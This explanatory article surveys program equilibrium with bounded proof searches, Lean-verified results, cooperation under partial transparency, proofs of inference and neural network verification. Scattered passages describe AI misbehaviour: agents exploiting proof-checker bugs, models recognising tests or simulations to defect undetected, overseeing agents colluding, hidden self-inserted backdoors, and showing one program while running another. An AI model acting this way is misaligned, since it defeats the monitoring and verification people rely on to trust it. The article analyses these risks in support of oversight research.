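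Critch states the theorem for any computable budget f(k) that grows fast enough compared with log k. His proof also needs S to *prove* that f grows this fast, which isn't always possible. For example, let f(k) be 0 if some number up to k encodes a proof of a contradiction in S, and k otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough. Let P(k) be the statement that no number up to k encodes such a proof. If P(k) were false, the budget would be 0 and no proof would fit in it. S can therefore verify that if P(k) has a proof within the budget, P(k) is true. The theorem as stated would then imply that S proves P(k) for all large k. That amounts to S proving its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

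"Internal domination" presumably means that S itself proves the growth condition, which would exclude this example. DupocBot isn't affected, because its budget is k and S can easily prove that k outgrows log k.

The argument for programs with different budgets has a smaller gap. It uses a rule that turns a proof about all numbers into a slightly longer proof about one number. The preprint states this rule only for things that S has proved, but then applies it to a proof that is only assumed to exist. That step requires S to prove that the rule works in general. The gap looks easy to fix, and this fix may be the repair that Levine has in mind.

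### Surprises and open problems from 2022

For large k, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other, just as their counterparts with unlimited searches do. They get 1 point each, while two copies of DupocBot(k) get 2 each, even though CupodBot seems more generous because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt policies more like DupocBot's.

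Critch and colleagues also list ten open problems. Several concern what two short programs do when they play each other, and the most natural of these is DupocBot against CupodBot. The paper's conjecture is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This would follow if the programs had to make opposite moves and CupodBot could not exploit DupocBot. The programs are mirror images, but that does not guarantee opposite moves, because the proof system might not treat the two moves alike. If proofs about defection were slightly shorter than proofs about cooperation, for instance, one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

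Another problem is whether two DupocBots can run on an ordinary computer. The sample code in the 2022 paper tries every string of the 100 printable characters in alphabetical order, which comes to about 10^80 strings with a budget of only 40 characters. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the search methods of existing proof software could make a practical version possible. The harder question is how much two programs could differ and still find their proofs in time.

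### Swapping the two moves

Duclaux and colleagues settled the match between DupocBot and CupodBot by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Their system S is PA with two extra symbols, C and D, for the moves, and an extra axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They include this axiom in both orders, so swapping C and D throughout any proof in S gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

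However, sentences of arithmetic refer to a program by its code number, which doesn't change when C and D are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that computes its code number from C and D. Swapping the symbols then turns the expression for DupocBot(k) into the one for CupodBot(k), and vice versa.

DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", and CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". Swapping C and D turns each sentence into the other, so either both have a proof within k symbols or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DupocBot. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

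This holds at every budget, and showing it doesn't require working out the length of any proof. But the result is about S, and the 2022 problem didn't specify a proof system. A system that handles the two moves differently could still give another outcome for some budgets.

The same paper corrects a mistake that Critch and colleagues made in 2022. DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof within k symbols of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues marked the question of what it does against CooperateBot as easy, and answered that both cooperate. In fact, for large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, which never defects. This is because "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give, in a few more symbols, a proof of the statement DIMCID searches for, and DIMCID would defect. The bounded version of Löb's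 theorem then implies that DIMCID does defect. DupocBot can therefore never find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so those two defect against each other, which settles another of the ten problems.

### What the Lean proofs secure

Such mistakes are easy to make by hand, which is one reason Duclaux and colleagues wrote all their results in Lean. They designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines, with around 11,000 theorems and lemmas.

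About 96,000 of those lines prove one fact, which Critch and colleagues had assumed in a stronger form. They assumed that if a statement has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists, using a number of symbols proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit for their system, a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem, because the argument can use a much smaller intermediate budget than √k, such as a power of log k. But it guarantees cooperation only for budgets too large to use in practice. Even ignoring all constants, (log₂ k)^16 stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold for cooperation may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper limit on the number of symbols needed.

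Lean's checking core, called the kernel, confirms that each theorem follows from the definitions and from Lean's three standard axioms. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions mean what they should. Duclaux and colleagues identify ten that matter, on top of an existing library for logic:

- **The proof system:** the language and axioms of S, the length of a proof, and the formula for □ₖ.
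- **References to programs:** the coding of programs as numbers, and the names that sentences use for programs and for other sentences.
- **Searches:** the templates for statements that a program can look for, and the exact sentence that a given search consults.
- **Running a program:** the way a simulated program refers to the two players, and the evaluator, which determines a program's move.

If the definition of length left out part of each proof, for example, Lean would accept correct proofs about the wrong budgets. The evaluator's result also depends on whether a short enough proof exists, but the evaluator doesn't search for one, because going through all the candidates would take far too long. The theorems therefore establish what the programs would do if they could finish, but not whether anybody could run them.

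The kernel could also have a bug that lets through a proof of a false statement. Developers have found such bugs in proof assistants before. The risk may be somewhat greater when language models write the proofs, because an agent that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something could exploit a bug without anyone noticing. Checking the proofs with a second kernel that other people wrote would help, but it wouldn't reveal a bad definition.

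### Proving that a search failed

The paper's main comparison covers twelve programs, or 78 pairs counting each program against itself. The Lean proofs settle 69 of them. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its budget, something that is true only because another program's search failed.

The match between DupocBot and CupodBot shows why this is difficult. DupocBot(k) defects, but CupodBot(k) finds no proof of this and so cooperates. DupocBot defects only because its own search fails, and S cannot prove within k symbols that the search fails. S can prove it with a longer proof, for instance by checking every candidate and finding that none works.

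Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving the consequences of a failed search sometimes takes a longer proof than the search allowed. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would have to defect, because S is sound, but finding the proof would make it cooperate. So there is no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects. The statement that AntiBot defects against its copy therefore follows from the failed search but has no proof of at most k symbols.

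AntiBot looks contrived, but the same difficulty affects CupodTrollBot(k), whose behaviour seems obvious. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot for every k. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, and nobody knows whether it can.

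A person would reason that DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so there is no proof that it is. S can prove that the two programs are different. However, it can't conclude that no proof says otherwise unless it also shows that it has no short proof of a falsehood. If S contained a contradiction, it would prove that DupocBot is CupodBot, along with everything else. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search failed therefore also shows that S has no contradiction of roughly that length. (The problem comes from the way CupodTrollBot works. If it simply compared the two texts, S could follow the comparison step by step.)

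Con(n) is the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove Con(n) for each particular n, since this is a finite check, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove it for all n at once. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proofs for particular n need at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0, which might be far fewer than n. If DupocBot(k) cooperated with CupodTrollBot(k) for some large k, S would have a proof of Con(n) with about n symbols, for an n close to k. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has shown whether such short proofs exist, so they report DupocBot as defecting by convention and then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

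This also undermines one of the main results for programs with unlimited searches, PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot, which relied on a proof in PA+1 that a search in PA fails. Duclaux and colleagues define a version of PrudentBot that runs both of its tests in S with a budget of k. Whether such a program exists was one of the ten open problems, and it does. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or with itself, depends on a proof about a failed search. In each match the programs either both cooperate or both defect, and nobody yet knows which.

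### How large must the budget be?

Even when a proof settles the outcome, it usually doesn't give the value of k at which the result starts to hold. CooperateBot's single line of code makes it cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot(k) cooperates with it once k is large enough, but their method shows only that this threshold exists and doesn't compute it. The same is true when two copies of DupocBot face each other.

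Levine turns this into a general problem. Suppose S has a proof with k symbols of "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. How many symbols can the shortest proof of P need, in terms of k and the length of P? Most of the length is not visible in the eight-line proof of Löb's theorem, because it comes from the steps that go from proving a statement to proving that it is provable. Levine asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants, which would show how many symbols are enough for the Löbian argument, as well as that a proof exists.

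A more modest goal is to find an explicit value of k above which two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate in a particular proof system. Levine also suggests starting by writing two such programs for a very weak proof system, running their searches, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Repeating this with longer programs would indicate whether the budget grows polynomially with program length. If it grew exponentially, a few extra lines of code could make the required search too long to run, even though the theorem would still guarantee cooperation for large enough k.

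## Cooperation when the other program is only partly known

DupocBot can only search for proofs about the text it receives, so even an enormous proof budget doesn't help if it doesn't know its opponent's code. The results so far assume that this text is complete and that the opponent really runs it. AI systems will often have much less information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues give two examples. An agent may be able to query a deployed model without access to its weights, and two agents may know little more than that they belong to the same model family or company.

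### Acting on a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by having both players choose from the same finite list of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list, and a rule called the transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces. If the map always gives probability 1 to the true opponent, each program can identify its opponent exactly, as in the previous two sections. If every opponent produces the same belief, the belief gives no information about the opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

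TauDupocBot is a version of DupocBot for this setting. For each program that has a positive probability, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the program would cooperate with TauDupocBot. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution. Suppose these programs have a total probability of 0.85 and DefectBot has the other 0.15. TauDupocBot then cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

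Nobody can exploit DupocBot, but this guarantee doesn't extend to TauDupocBot. In the example, the opponent may be DefectBot, and with a caution of 0.8 TauDupocBot cooperates anyway. Each proof also covers only what a program does when it is certain that it faces TauDupocBot, but the real opponent, like TauDupocBot, acts on a belief that may be vague.

### Undetectable deviations

Information about a player's program is useless to its opponent if the player can switch to a program that makes a different move without changing the belief the opponent receives. The opponent responds to both programs in the same way, so it can't reward one or punish the other.

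Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a definition. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive and every possible move, the list contains a program that makes that move on that belief and that the opponent can't distinguish from the original. They prove this theorem for players who don't choose at random:

**If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game.**

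An equilibrium of the ordinary game is a pair of moves such that neither player would gain by changing only its own move. The proof of the theorem starts with the moves that the two programs make in any program equilibrium. Let x be the first player's best reply to the second player's move. By assumption, the first player could have submitted a program that makes move x and looks the same to the second player. The second player's program would then have received the same belief and made the same move, so the first player would have got the payoff for x against that move. Switching programs is never profitable in a program equilibrium, so the first player's actual move must already be as good as x. The same argument applies to the second player, so the two moves are an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

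The other direction is easier. If two moves are an equilibrium of the ordinary game, the players can submit programs that always make those moves. Neither program responds to what it receives, so a player who switches programs can change only their own move, which can't raise their payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only ordinary equilibrium is mutual defection. If even one player can deviate undetectably, neither player cooperates in equilibrium. By the first half of the proof, that player defects in any equilibrium. The other player must then defect too, because a lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff and could do better by submitting DefectBot.

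Testing a model can leave a gap of this kind. An agent that sees only how its opponent behaves on test inputs can't detect different behaviour on other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter such behaviour only if the opponent can't distinguish a test from the real situation. They connect this to the concern that AI models may recognise evaluations.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

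The theorem leaves open how much players who can detect deviations need to know before they can cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a list of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Their payoffs differ slightly from the earlier ones. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

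Duclaux and colleagues began with full transparency and allowed players to choose their programs at random. The equilibria form three groups. Both players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another, while the third contains a symmetric equilibrium in which they both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs become more common if they earn more than the average. Every population they tried ended up fully cooperative, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

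They then varied the transparency, which they measured as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. They raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and repeated this for nine levels of caution. The beliefs reflected how similarly the programs behave in one version of the experiment and how similar their code is in the other.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, or 0.07 if beliefs were based on code. With a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency for either kind of belief, because such a program defects if it gives even a tiny probability to an opponent that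 it would defect against.

The thresholds depend on the eight programs and on what is assumed about the matches that the Lean proofs left undecided. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. A more serious limitation is that players can't add programs to the list. If two TauDupocBots cooperate and a new program is added that produces the same belief as TauDupocBot but always defects, either player could switch to it and get 3 instead of 2. Anyone with a neural network's weights can make new variants by training it further.

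Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in preventing cooperation. If AI agents are supposed to check each other's work, mutual cooperation means they collude against the people who rely on them. A designer could try to prevent this by limiting what the agents learn about one another. The experiment supports this idea in principle, but a threshold such as 0.48 does not indicate where the danger begins for language models.

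### Running the opponent instead of reading it

A network's weights are hard to understand but easy to run, so an agent with a copy of its opponent could simulate it and copy its move. As the second section explained, two programs that do this wait for each other forever. Levine describes a simple solution, which is to skip the simulation a small fraction of the time. Oesterheld studied a program of this kind in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019).

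Suppose the program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and makes the same move as the simulated opponent. If Ann and Bob both submit this program, Ann's move might come about like this:

1. Ann's program draws a random number and, as it does 95% of the time, starts a simulation of Bob's program.
2. The simulated copy of Bob's program also draws a number and starts a simulation of Ann's program.
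3. This simulated copy of Ann's program gets the 5% result and cooperates without looking.
4. The copy of Bob's program makes the same move, so it cooperates.
5. Ann's program makes the same move as that copy, so it cooperates too.

Bob's program works out its move the same way. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others follow, however long the chain is, so Ann and Bob always cooperate. The average chain contains 20 runs, including the first, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains contain more than 100 runs.

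Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. With the payoffs from the experiment, a player's average payoff is three times the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. Suppose Bob switches to a program that cooperates with Ann's program with probability q. Ann's program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, so Bob averages 3(0.05 + 0.95q) − q, or 0.15 + 1.85q. This is highest when q is 1, which gives Bob the same 2 as before. If Bob submits DefectBot, he averages only 0.15, and Ann loses a little because her program still cooperates 5% of the time.

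This method needs no proof system and no proof budget. Levine reports that its proponents consider it more robust and "less mind-bending" than the approach based on Löb's theorem. Simulation gets harder with three players, because each run that doesn't stop must simulate two opponents. At a stopping probability of 0.05, each run starts 1.9 others on average, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study programs that also work for larger groups, including programs that share a source of random numbers so that runs at the same depth can stop together.

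The calculation for Bob assumes that his program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real match. If it could recognise simulations, it could cooperate in them and defect in the match, which is another undetectable deviation and would get him 3. A language model might recognise a simulation from many clues, such as the date, the length of the conversation or whether its tools respond normally. To prevent this, Ann would have to reproduce all of them, and she would also need a copy of the model that Bob really uses.

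### Cooperating with similar programs

In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study games in which the only information each program receives about the other is a number measuring how much the two differ. They prove that, with a suitable measure, this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the source code.

For example, suppose each player submits a threshold, and the difference between two programs is the difference between their thresholds. Each program receives this difference plus its own random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no greater than its threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference is 0 and the total never exceeds 1, so they always cooperate and get 2 each.

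Now suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it sometimes defects, which makes the difference 0.1. This player cooperates only when its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, while its opponent cooperates 90% of the time. The player's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is less than 2. Every other threshold also gives less than 2. Lowering the threshold makes the programs less similar, so the opponent cooperates less often, and the player loses more from this than it gains by defecting.

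Oesterheld and colleagues also trained small neural networks to play such games. Networks that started from random weights tended to learn to defect. They could learn to cooperate if they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random networks. So trained networks can learn to use a signal of similarity without proving anything about each other, though the game was artificial and there was no guarantee for any particular pair.

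A poor measure of similarity would make the signal useless. If the measure counts changed words, somebody could change "cooperate" to "defect" in one program and the two programs would still look almost identical, so the opponent would have little reason to respond. Knowing only that two agents belong to the same model family is even worse, since a developer can train a model to defect without removing it from the family.

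### Showing one program and running another

All these methods can fail if an agent lies about which program it is. *Proof of Collusion*, a speculative online post, describes hypothetical AI systems that prove facts about their own networks and use cryptography to share those proofs without revealing their weights. The post includes Nisan Stiennon's objection that such a proof shows only that an agent has a program with the right properties. An agent could write DupocBot, present it as its own source code and defect as soon as the other side cooperates.

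The player now chooses two programs, one to show and one to run, and the opponent's belief depends only on the first. The player can keep showing the same program while running one that makes any move it wants. This fully meets the definition of an undetectable deviation, so mutual defection is the only outcome of an equilibrium without random choices, even if only one player can do this. The theorems about DupocBot are still correct, but its proof is now about the program shown rather than the one being run.

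Stiennon suggests that secure enclaves, secure boot, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs could together show that the program being run is the one the opponent analysed. Secure enclaves are protected areas of a chip that make hardware attestation possible. In attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. The opponent can then compare this fingerprint with that of the program it analysed. Attestation can happen before either side moves, which is useful if nobody can undo a move.

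*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but dependent on trust in the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Stiennon includes the factories because a compromised chip could sign any fingerprint. Even an uncompromised chip can only certify its own software, and the move might come from a second computer belonging to the agent's owner.

*Proof of Collusion* also considers backdoors. While modifying itself, an AI system could add a hidden behaviour that appears only under specific conditions and that nobody could feasibly find. Its opponent could then miss the deviation even if it had all the weights the system actually runs on.

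### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptographic proofs of inference offer a similar assurance without relying on a chip manufacturer. Researchers developed them mostly for a more ordinary problem. A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the company used a smaller one. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the aim as proving that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, F is the inference computation, W is the weights, x is the prompt and r is a random seed that the company didn't choose. In outline, it works like this:

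1. The company publishes a commitment to W. This is a short fingerprint, and finding other weights that match it is computationally infeasible.
2. The customer sends the prompt, and the seed is fixed.
3. The company runs the model and uses a record of every intermediate value to construct the proof.
4. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, without needing the weights.

The proof turns the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime. Most of these calculations are matrix products, whose entries are long sums. A method called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2^n terms in n rounds. In each round, the company answers a random challenge that halves the problem, and if it lied about the sum, it will almost certainly fail a later check. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the proof shows that each pair of input and output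 appears in a fixed table.

This kind of proof differs from the derivations in Lean in that a false claim could pass by luck, though the probability is tiny. Solberg bounds it at 2^−103 for Sable under an idealised model of the hash function. Some proof systems are zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights or other private data except that the claim is true. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that around 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. He recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

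Rounding is a problem here too, so Sable replaces the original model with a version that uses only integers and specifies every rounding step. The company must run this version, which isn't equivalent to the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Any earlier safety test of the original would therefore be evidence about a slightly different model from the one the company runs.

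### What a proof of inference costs

Proving times have fallen quickly. The table lists some of the largest models for which developers have reported speeds. Time per token is the total proving time divided by the number of tokens processed.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Time per token | Hardware | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 seconds | One A100 GPU | Xia and colleagues |
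| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 seconds | One H100 GPU | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 111 tokens per second | 0.009 seconds | One H100 GPU | Solberg |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because the systems use different hardware, security levels and number formats. Xia and colleagues took the Attestable figure from a company's blog post, which was not peer reviewed. Anthropic's FlashProve handles by far the largest model, but that model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one generated token, given a stretch of 1,024 tokens, and it doesn't check random sampling. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including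 the sampling and the decision to stop.

Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. This overhead is acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every message. FlashProve's proofs are much smaller, at around 19 megabytes, and also hide the weights.

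Checking only part of a computation can reduce the work further. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the company reveal the values and weights along a path through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to construct a proof, while the lighter method committed to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then opened each requested value in a fraction of a millisecond. But a proof about part of a computation gives a weaker guarantee, since a company could cheat in a part that nobody checks.

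Mistakes in the software are another risk. Solberg reports that Anthropic proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it.

### From a verified output to a verified move

A proof of inference doesn't solve Stiennon's problem by itself. An agent could prove that its published model answered "cooperate" and then use another system to defect. To prevent this, the rules of the game must connect the proof to the move. For example, both players could publish commitments to their weights, and a referee could accept a move only if it came with a proof that the committed model had produced it.

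The referee would also have to fix the prompt and the random seed. Otherwise, a player using the right weights could still add a hidden instruction to defect, or rerun the model until it happened to defect, without being detected. Such a referee is realistic for trades on a platform that controls the payments. It is much harder to imagine one for an agreement not to do something, such as secretly training a more powerful model, because a proof that one computation took place can't rule out others.

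Neither attestation nor a proof of inference establishes that a model is safe. A proof of inference is just as valid when the model's answer is deceptive. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), by Xia and colleagues, moves a little closer to a claim about behaviour by describing how a developer can prove that a committed model achieves a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose. The estimated proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model is 131 seconds for 512 tokens, based on separate benchmarks of individual operations with artificial data. Such a proof could stop a developer from inventing test results, but a score on the chosen inputs doesn't limit what the model does on other inputs.

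To cooperate as FairBots do, two language models would each still need a proof that the other's committed weights lead it to cooperate.

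## Proving properties directly from the weights

Such a proof would have to start from the weights. Researchers in neural network verification have worked on proofs of this kind for about a decade, mostly for small networks that classify images or control machines. They take the weights as given, without asking why training produced them or what each unit is for, and try to prove a worst-case bound, which is a limit that holds for every input in a stated set.

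Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out the problem formally. Let f be the function that the network computes, X a set of inputs and ψ a condition on the output. The task is to decide whether

**ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.**

In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which the condition fails, and proves the property by showing that none exists. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. X is usually a box, in which each input number has its own lower and upper limit.

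### Intervals and cases

Suppose somebody wants to prove that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each unit in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. Each unit can reach 1, but they can't both do so for the same x, and the intervals don't include that information.

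Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, the output is −x. Both cases give a range of 0 to 1, which is exact.

One split happened to settle both units here. A unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within X. In general, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10^90 cases.

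No known method always avoids this growth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding out whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof shows how to turn any problem of a standard type, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems based on the same idea. One way to build such a network is as follows:

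1. Use one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the unit ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. To exclude fractions, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends.
4. Ask whether any input makes all of these quantities zero. Such an input exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

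A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. A counterexample is always short, because it is just an input. But unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, no proof system can provide, for every network without a counterexample, a short proof that none exists. Like the hardness results for transformers in the first section, these results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

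### Lines instead of intervals

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how units depend on the same inputs. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the unit's graph. For z between −1 and 1, it is (z + 1)/2.

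In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves exactly 1, which proves the claim without any splitting. For the lower bound, using the same λ for both units gives 0, which is also exact. Using 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second would give x, which can be as low as −1. A method called α-CROWN therefore adjusts λ step by step to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

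In a deeper network, the CROWN family of methods works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit with the lines that bound it, until it has bounded the output above and below by linear functions of the original inputs. The largest value of a linear function on a box is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one of its limits.

Lines aren't always tight enough to prove a true bound. The one-line program from the first section, ReLU(x − y) + y, returns the larger of x and y, so if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output does too. Intervals give an upper bound of 2. Lines give (x − y + 1)/2 + y, which equals (x + y + 1)/2 and can reach 1.5. Proving the true limit of 1 requires splitting into cases again. The output is x if x is at least y, and y otherwise, and neither exceeds 1.

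Most leading verifiers combine lines and cases in a procedure called branch-and-bound:

1. Compute bounds for the whole region, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise, divide the region in two, either by fixing the sign of an undecided unit's input or by cutting the range of one of the network's inputs.
3. Compute new bounds for each part and discard every part in which they prove the property.
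4. Divide the remaining parts again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Step 3 saves work because discarding one part also removes all the cases inside it. β-CROWN builds the splits into the calculation of the bounds, which lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of parts at once. For ReLU networks, this search is complete in principle, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

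### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues developed their solver for a real application, ACAS Xu, which is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design used a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and the system's developers trained 45 small networks as a compact replacement. Each network receives five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

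One of the ten properties in the 2017 paper is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues defined "directly ahead" as within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, and set ranges for the distance and speeds. The resulting property is much more useful than a statement about one test flight, because it covers every combination of values in those ranges.

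Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

### What verifiers can handle now

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools run on cloud computers of equal cost. They earn 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for each incorrect result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year with 2,575 solved instances, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437.

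α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 instances and 467 networks. It solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool called Vibecheck came second with 92%, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT with 79% and 78% of the instances. Branch-and-bound makes a large difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the instances and produced only 544 proofs.

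The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4 thousand | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
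| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its properties start with changes to a single pixel, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances unsolved.

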